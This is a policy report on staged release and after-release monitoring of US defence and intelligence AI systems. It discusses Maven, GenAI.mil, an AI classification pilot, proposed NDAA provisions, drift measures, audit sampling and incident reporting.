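The most reliable fallback is people who can still do the work without AI. In Case A, analysts could pick 500 of each month's 4,000 daylight images from the old list of sites, without seeing the flags. At the rate in the earlier trial, they would find about 31 important images a month. Taking the last 500 images off the model's queue would lose fewer than 75 important ones, since the queue puts the best candidates first. But analysts would stay in practice, and over a year the agency would collect about 375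 important images for a new capture-recapture estimate.

### Three real releases

#### Maven's exercises

The Maven Smart System came closest to this kind of release. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, as CSET describes. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise, according to the Department of War. At first it covered only one task, in which software picked out possible targets and passed them to a unit that could fire on them, according to one of the corps' generals quoted in MeriTalk (2024). Later rounds added other services, government agencies and more companies. The corps completed another round in spring 2026, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the corps refines its methods each time.

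Repeated exercises let the same soldiers report a fault and see in the next round whether the engineers had fixed it. The exercises are good evidence about speed. The general told C4ISRNET that the time needed to pass on a target had fallen to less than a minute. They are weaker evidence about accuracy in other settings, as Maven's results in snow and in the Philippines show.

The corps' commander, Michael Kurilla, who knew Maven well, then moved to US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, and introduced elements of the software there. Under the four-stage scheme, the system would have gone back to shadow running, because the terrain and the adversary were different and the targets were real. In 2026, more than five years after the first exercise, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a formal programme of record (CSET, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making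 as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026).

#### GenAI.mil

By contrast, the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial language models, in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. Officials expected ChatGPT to follow in early July 2026 (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It arrived on 31 August, together with Grok.

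The department added suppliers one after another, limited the portal to unclassified work and held back some of ChatGPT's features for later, but it didn't start with a small number of users. Skipping that step seems reasonable for filling in travel forms, one of the intended uses, because somebody will notice a wrong form and can correct it. But the portal also supports planning and policy work, where a mistake is harder to spot, and a single approval covers both kinds of work.

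That approval concerns security. ChatGPT joined the portal "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). It and Grok cleared Impact Level 5, the standard for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. The standard doesn't cover whether their answers are right, but users who see an official portal may assume that somebody has also checked the answers.

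Security approvals didn't move from less to more sensitive work either. In May 2026, four months before ChatGPT reached the unclassified portal, the Pentagon cleared eight companies, including OpenAI, to put AI on secret and more highly classified networks. But the announcement gave no date for making the models available on those networks.

#### The classification pilot

In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI for deciding how secret a piece of information is. A "small-scale deployment" of a system developed by the Air Force must begin within six months, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the single authoritative reference for all of the department's original classification decisions, which designated officials have made until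 now.

The case for automation is strong. In an August notice to industry, officials blamed current manual methods for high error rates and frequent over-classification, and described a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of CNAS agrees that over-classification is a problem and thinks most of the information isn't very sensitive. But he worries about the information that is sensitive, and about how short the pilot appears to be.

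Under-classification is much harder to detect than over-classification, because someone who needs an over-classified document may complain, while an adversary who reads an under-classified one will keep quiet. If the system under-classified 0.1 percent of the backlog, it would expose 140,000 pages. By the rule for clean trials, testers would need about 3,000 independent pages without such an error to show that the rate was below 0.1 percent. Given the error rates in the August notice, they can't rely on past decisions to judge the system, so several classification officials would have to review a sample afresh.

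Wallin also points out that an adversary can sometimes work out a secret by combining several documents, none of which reveals it alone. Page-by-page marking would miss this danger. A red team could test for it by taking everything the system had released about one programme and trying to reconstruct what was still secret.

In a sensible second stage, the system would propose classifications for one type of document at a time, and an official would confirm them. The Air Force built the system and its top civilian official will run the pilot, so someone outside the service should judge whether the pilot succeeded.

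### Sandboxes and the 2027 proposal

Before shadow running, people can try out AI in a *sandbox*, a computing environment isolated from operational systems. Section 1534 of the 2026 defence authorisation act required the Pentagon to set up a sandbox task force by 1 April 2026 and brief Congress on its goals by 1 August (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")*, 2025). The sandboxes must suit everyone from beginners to experts, which lets analysts make their first mistakes where nobody will act on them.

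The task force must also look for ways to streamline "authority to operate" approvals for sandboxes. The act defines this approval as a senior official's decision to accept the risk of running a system, based on security controls rather than tests of accuracy.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from a legal research group, points out that the section doesn't directly address how a successful experiment moves into real operations. The task force will have to plan how to judge when an experiment is ready to leave the sandbox. In Case A, the model could be ready when it runs reliably on stored images and has a written plan for shadow running. Good results on stored images alone shouldn't take it straight to analysts' screens.

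Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposes a rapid deployment framework. It would write the Pentagon's existing 30-day target into law as an objective for shared platforms such as GenAI.mil, but not for a model that serves a single mission, like Case A.

The framework would require a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status, which would make rollback much easier. It would also have to comply with existing rules on test and evaluation. But it would only require measuring the time taken to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update systems, and officials would report to Congress each year on progress towards the 30-day objective. If that report also included the share of systems with evidence of accuracy in their stated use, officials would have a reason to care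 about accuracy as well as speed.

Section 1501 of the same text comes close to a rule for pulling back a deployed system. After an AI incident serious enough to need a department-wide response, officials would have to confirm that any fixes in the corrective plan were in place before operational use continued. Near misses would also count as incidents.

The framework and the incident rule are not yet law, and will take effect only if the act that Congress finally passes includes them. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk reported. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a text agreed with the Senate, but the two chambers still disagreed about whether to combine it with other bills (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*).

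### Whether early stages predict later use

Critics of staged release can argue that the early stages are too unlike the later ones to reveal much about later performance. Shadow running in Case A might take place in peacetime, over familiar ground, with analysts who have time to think. An adversary has no reason to adapt to a model that nobody uses yet. Three months of good results could make officials more confident just before the system meets conditions that were absent from the trial. By then, they may have spent too much to abandon it easily.

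Each stage supports a claim only about conditions like its own. Good results in the desert justify wider use only there. Before using the model in a snowy region, the agency can run it there in shadow mode. Before using it at a wartime pace, the agency can run an exercise at that pace with a red team setting out decoys. Releasing the system to everyone at once wouldn't make the earlier tests more realistic, and the agency would meet the same surprises with more people relying on the system.

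This reply works well for terrain, weather and workload, which an agency can sample in advance. It is weaker for the first weeks of a war, when an adversary may reveal methods it has kept hidden for years. An agency could then return the model to full review on the first day of fighting and keep it there until analysts have checked enough new images to estimate recall again. This would slow the work when the agency has the least time to spare, so officials should decide before a war which uses they would restrict and how many analysts the extra checking would need.

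## Monitoring after release

Even if nobody changes a system, it can become less accurate after release because its inputs, or what they mean, have changed since testing. This is called *drift*. Maven's detection scores fell on data from the war in Ukraine. Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged harmless conversations when nuclear weapons and the Middle East were in the news.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) combines what participants said with a review of 87 papers. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring and found few. They also had trouble detecting drift, and often lacked reliable answers to score live outputs against. The study collects problems and opinions,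 so it can't show how often monitoring catches a failing system.

### Signals that need no labels

An agency can monitor five things without knowing any correct answers: the inputs, the number of flags, the model's confidence, how often two models disagree, and how often users override the system. It needs a baseline for each, which it can record during shadow running.

One common measure of drift in the inputs is the *population stability index*. The agency sorts inputs into groups, compares each group's share now with its share during testing, and adds up the results:

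index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose winter arrives in Case A:

| Images | Share in testing | Share this month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight, no snow | 75% | 60% | 0.033 |
| Haze or poor light, no snow | 23% | 25% | 0.002 |
| Snow | 2% | 15% | 0.262 |

The index is about 0.30, nearly all of it from snow. A group adds to the total whether it grows or shrinks, so changes can't cancel out. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change, but the agency can set a better limit by comparing past months in which the model worked well. A test of statistical significance would be little use because, with a million images a month, it would flag a rise in snow from 2.0 to 2.1 percent.

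The index measures change, which may or may not affect accuracy. It also barely registers rare objects. If the number of images that appear to show a launcher doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, an index with one group for those images and one for the rest would be only 0.0007. The other signals have similar gaps:

| Signal | Can move while accuracy holds | Can hold while accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Snow arrives, and the model handles it well | An adversary replaces launchers with identical-looking decoys |
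| Number of flags | More real launchers move into the open | The model misses 450 more important images and adds 450 false alarms |
| Confidence | A new version reports scores on a different scale | The model is just as confident about decoys |
| Disagreement between models | A supplier improves one of them | The same decoys fool both |
| User overrides | New analysts distrust the system and reject good outputs | Tired analysts stop checking |

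User overrides are the easiest of these to misread, because the override rate can stay the same while more errors get through. Suppose the Case B assistant makes a serious error in 10 percent of its drafts and analysts catch 62 percent of those errors, as in the earlier trial. They correct 6.2 percent of drafts, and 3.8 percent go out with a serious error. Later the error rate doubles to 20 percent, but analysts are busier and catch only 31 percent of the errors. They still correct 6.2 percent of drafts, but now 13.8 percent go out with a serious error. Planting errors in a few drafts would reveal that analysts are catching a smaller share.

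Some participants in the NIST workshops warned of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are under pressure to score well on it. If an agency rewards developers for a low override rate, they have a reason to make drafts more persuasive, whether or not the drafts are more accurate.

An alarm from any of these signals is a reason to collect labels. One participant said it was unclear what to do once monitoring finds an anomaly, so the agency should write down its response in advance. In Case A, if the index passes 0.25, analysts might review 500 flagged images from the group that grew and compare the precision with the test results. They would also need to review a sample of unflagged images to look for misses.

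### Audit samples

An *audit sample* is a random set of live outputs that experts check. Suppose the Case B assistant now helps produce 1,000 drafts a week, and 5 percent of them normally contain a serious error. Experts check 100 of them each week and raise an alarm if ten or more contain a serious error.

At the normal error rate of 5 percent, the agency gets a false alarm in 2.8 percent of weeks, or about once every 35 weeks. If the error rate doubles to 10 percent, the chance of an alarm rises to 55 percent a week, and the first alarm comes after 1.8 weeks on average. A smaller rise, to 7 percent, takes about six weeks to detect.

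Raising the alarm level to 12 would reduce false alarms, but the audit would take much longer to detect a small rise. The weekly rule also wastes information, because it treats nine errors in a week the same as none. A *cumulative sum* test keeps a running total. Each week the agency adds the number of errors, subtracts six, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches nine. Weeks with 8, 7, 9, 7 and 8 errors would bring the total to 2, 3, 6, 7 and then 9, raising an alarm even though no single week had ten errors.

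| Alarm rule | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a rise to 7% | Average weeks to detect a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in a week | 35 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 12 errors in a week | 234 | 21 | 3.4 |
| Running total of 9 | 172 | 9 | 3 |

The running total suits an agency that worries about slow decline. An agency that fears a sudden failure could add a high weekly limit, such as 15 errors.

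If each check takes an hour, 100 drafts a week will occupy two or three full-time experts. They should choose which drafts to check after the assistant has written them, so that nothing in its instructions or folder can reveal the selection.

#### Rare, grave errors

The same audit is very slow to detect a change in the rate of a rare error. Suppose the assistant invents a source in one draft in 1,000. Experts who check 100 drafts a week will see an invented source about once every ten weeks, with a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 30 weeks. This error is 50 times rarer than the ordinary kind, so it takes about 50 weeks of auditing to get as much information about it as one week gives about ordinary errors. If the rate doubled, detecting the change with the equivalent of the first rule in the table would take about 90 weeks.

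A large increase in one type of error can also be hard to detect in the overall error rate. If invented sources became ten times as common, the overall rate would rise only from 5 to 5.9 percent. The weekly rule would take about 14 weeks to trigger an alarm, and by then about 140 drafts with invented sources would have gone out.

Grave errors therefore need a separate count, and each one that experts find needs an investigation. At the higher rate, experts would find the first after about a week and a half. Software can check all 1,000 drafts for this particular error by confirming that every report a draft cites is in the folder. It can't do the same for drafts that reverse the meaning of a real report. To find errors like that, experts can check a larger share of the drafts on subjects where a mistake would do the most harm, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

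### Answers that arrive years later

Audits compare a draft with its sources. Whether its main judgment was right may become clear only years later, and the agency can use that answer only if it kept the right records. For each judgment in Case B, the log should contain:

- the folder as it was on the day, since databases change
- the assistant's draft, its version and its instructions
- the analyst's edits and the final text
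- the probability, the deadline and what would count as the event happening
- who received the judgment and what they did about it

Suppose the assistant gives a 30 percent chance that a country will test a missile by the end of 2028, and the analyst changes this to 50 percent. If the test happens, the assistant's Brier score on that question is 0.49 and the analyst's is 0.25. One result proves little, but after a few hundred the agency can learn whether analysts' changes make forecasts better or worse. It can make this comparison only if it keeps the assistant's original forecasts as well as the published text.

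By the time correct answers arrive, the agency will have replaced the model several times, so the answers are a poor guide to the current version. They are more useful for checking the audit, in which experts mark the model's reasoning. Suppose 200 old judgments now have answers. Experts gave good marks to the reasoning behind 120 of them, and 96 of those (80 percent) were right. Of the other 80, 44 (55 percent) were right. The agency would then have some evidence that the marks predict accuracy, and could rely on them more while it waits for newer answers.

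Such a log is hard to keep. Rao and colleagues report that records are often scattered across parts of a system, and that tracking performance over long periods takes extra logging. In intelligence work, the answer may also be in a compartment that the monitoring team can't access. Someone with access to both the compartment and the log has to match the answer with the original judgment, and the agency should name that person when it starts the log.

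### When acting on an output changes the answer

If the Case B assistant warns that militants will attack an embassy, the ambassador evacuates it, and no attack follows, a simple scoring program would mark the warning as wrong. The log should record the evacuation so that the agency can score the case separately. Dropping every case in which officials acted would also distort the score, because officials act mostly on the strongest warnings.

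The agency may still be able to check some parts of the warning. Captured documents or a prisoner's account might show that the militants had a plan. Otherwise, the agency should record the case as "unknown" and report how many such cases there are.

Feedback can also distort the agency's records by changing where it looks. Suppose an eastern and a western region each contain 100 launchers. Satellites cover 60 percent of the launchers in the east and 40 percent in the west, and the Case A model finds 90 percent of those covered, which is 54 in the east and 36 in the west. Each month, officials shift ten percentage points of coverage to the region where the model found more. After three months, coverage is 90 percent in the east and 10 percent in the west, and the model finds 81 launchers in the east and 9 in the west. The records now make it look as if launchers have left the west, even though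 none has moved.

Retraining the model on those images would reinforce the mistake, since few of them come from the west. To prevent this, the agency can choose a fixed share of each month's images at random, regardless of which ones the model flagged. This random sample allows a fair comparison between the regions and reduces verification bias.

A similar problem arises in Case B when an assistant's summary goes into the archive and a later folder includes it as a source. The next draft then appears to have two sources for a claim that came from one report. The agency can label every text the assistant helped to write and require drafts to cite the original report.

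Users change too. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in people's behaviour as they use these systems. An analyst who reads the assistant's drafts for a year may start to adopt its framing of problems. Having some analysts assess the same folders on their own before they see its drafts would help the agency notice this shift.

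### Updates and expiry dates

Suppliers release new versions faster than most agencies can test them. Participants in the NIST workshops also found it hard to ensure that they could monitor new features of a product they already used, and that the features complied with policy before anyone turned them on. An agency's contract should require the supplier to give notice of every change, and the agency should keep new features such as memory or web search off until it has tested them.

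It should also run a fixed set of test cases every week, even when the supplier has announced nothing. Suppose the Case B assistant usually includes 87 to 93 percent of the important facts in 200 stored folders. If it suddenly includes only 78 percent, the system has probably changed. The stored folders never change, so they can't reveal drift in the world. Comparing them with the audit helps to locate a fault:

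| Fixed test cases | Audit of live drafts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The system has changed |
| Same | Worse | The inputs have changed, or analysts are checking less carefully |
| Worse | Same | Analysts are correcting the new errors, or the change affects work they rarely do |

Developers should not see these cases, and the agency should replace some of them regularly.

When the supplier announces an update, the agency can test the new version on the fixed cases first and then run it in shadow beside the old one. It doesn't have to repeat the whole operator trial for every small update. But if the new version writes more fluently or shows its evidence differently, analysts may catch fewer of its errors, so the agency should at least repeat the test with planted errors.

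Evidence can go out of date without any update. Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence about agents can come only from real use, which makes the decision to field one a "continuing act". They recommend giving the remaining uncertainty expiry conditions and an owner. The same approach would work for Case A:

| Evidence | Expires after | Expires sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in clear daylight | 12 months | The model, threshold or sensor changes, or the drift index passes 0.25 |
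| Analysts find more with the model | 12 months | Their training or reading capacity changes a lot |
| The red team's best net cuts recall to 30% | 6 months | The adversary starts using a new net or decoy |
| Analysts reject most planted false flags | 3 months | The workload doubles |

The periods are examples, and a named official should be responsible for each row. If the evidence expires before somebody renews it, the system returns to the previous stage. Without a consequence like this, staff short of time will let the dates pass. An official could extend a deadline once, in writing, if moving the system back would do more harm.

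Renewal does not have to involve a new study each time, because the images that analysts already choose without seeing the flags would provide a new estimate of recall every year.

Congress may require something similar. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 text would make the Pentagon set timelines for reviewing both weapons with autonomous functions and AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force. It would also require procedures for fielding these systems quickly after material changes in software, models, data or "operational context". The last phrase would cover a model that moves from the desert to the snow with no change in its code. The text sets no threshold for how large a change must be to count as material.

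### Incident reporting

Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Most failures on classified systems will never reach the news, which participants said incident monitoring depends on heavily.

Section 1501 of the same House text would create one programme for the whole Department of Defense and send both kinds of report to a single official. It counts four kinds of event as an AI incident:

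- The system causes unintended harm.
- It operates outside its approved limits.
- It seriously degrades performance in real or realistic conditions.
- It behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The false report about the Chinese ship would probably fall under the last of these. The official would decide whether each incident needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response, and could coordinate retesting or restrictions on use. The programme would protect service members, civilian staff and contractors who report problems in good faith, and give investigators timely access to logs and model information. Congress would get yearly figures from 2027 to 2031.

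The proposed Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents calls for "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes some of the program's details as vague. The program would cover the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which are part of the department, but not the CIA.

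The programme is not yet law. According to MeriTalk, it is in the defence bill that the House passed in July, by 216 votes to 212 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill had failed 50 to 46 a week earlier. Democrats objected to the military action involving Iran and the bill's overall funding, not to the incident programme. Congress has passed a defence act every year since 1961, as *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* notes, but the two chambers had not passed the final FY2027 act by 8 December.

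A separate Senate bill would put duties on suppliers with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, with some further conditions. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the proposal, which comes from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. At least every 90 days, they would also have to confirm that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete. Because the bill's main aim is security, a gradual loss of accuracy might never trigger a report.

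Neither proposal would show how often a system fails. Suppose reports about the Case B assistant rise from five to fifteen a month after officials promise not to punish anyone for a mistake. The assistant may be getting worse, or staff may feel safer about reporting. The agency needs the audit to tell which. Incident reports also leave out misses that nobody noticed. They are most useful as a source of new cases for the weekly test set.

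### Monitoring across classified networks

Security classification separates the people who see an AI system fail from those who could fix it. A company that runs a public chatbot can look for faults in its own records, but on a classified network it may not be allowed to see the questions, the answers or the logs. One workshop participant asked how to monitor a system on an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to outside networks. Rao and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

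The simplest remedy is for some of the developer's staff to get security clearances and work inside the agency. If that isn't possible, the agency can try to recreate the failure with harmless material. Suppose a Case B draft reverses the meaning of a secret report. Agency staff can write a fictional report with the same structure and run the same model on it. If the error recurs, they can send the fictional report to the developer once a classification officer approves it. If the error doesn't recur, the cause may lie in details they had to remove, and the developer will get little more than a description of the failure.

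Repairs have to go the other way, from the developer to the agency. The developer may fix a fault in the public version within days, while the classified copy waits for a security review and a transfer. The delay does give the agency a chance to test the new version first, because the supplier can't change a model on an air-gapped network unless somebody brings it in.

Separate networks can also hide a pattern of errors. If five agencies each see one invented source in a month, each may dismiss it as bad luck. A central office could recognise a common fault from a few details, such as the model version, the type of error and the date, without seeing the secret text. Section 1501 would give the Pentagon such an office. Section 1521 would require a plan to modernise the Pentagon's top secret networks, including better data sharing between them, but the plan would be classified.

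The Senate bill, as Vincent describes it, concerns what companies must tell the Pentagon. Developers also need users to tell them about failures on networks the developers can't see. An agency can commit to this reporting in its contracts now, for example by promising a monthly count of errors by type and version.
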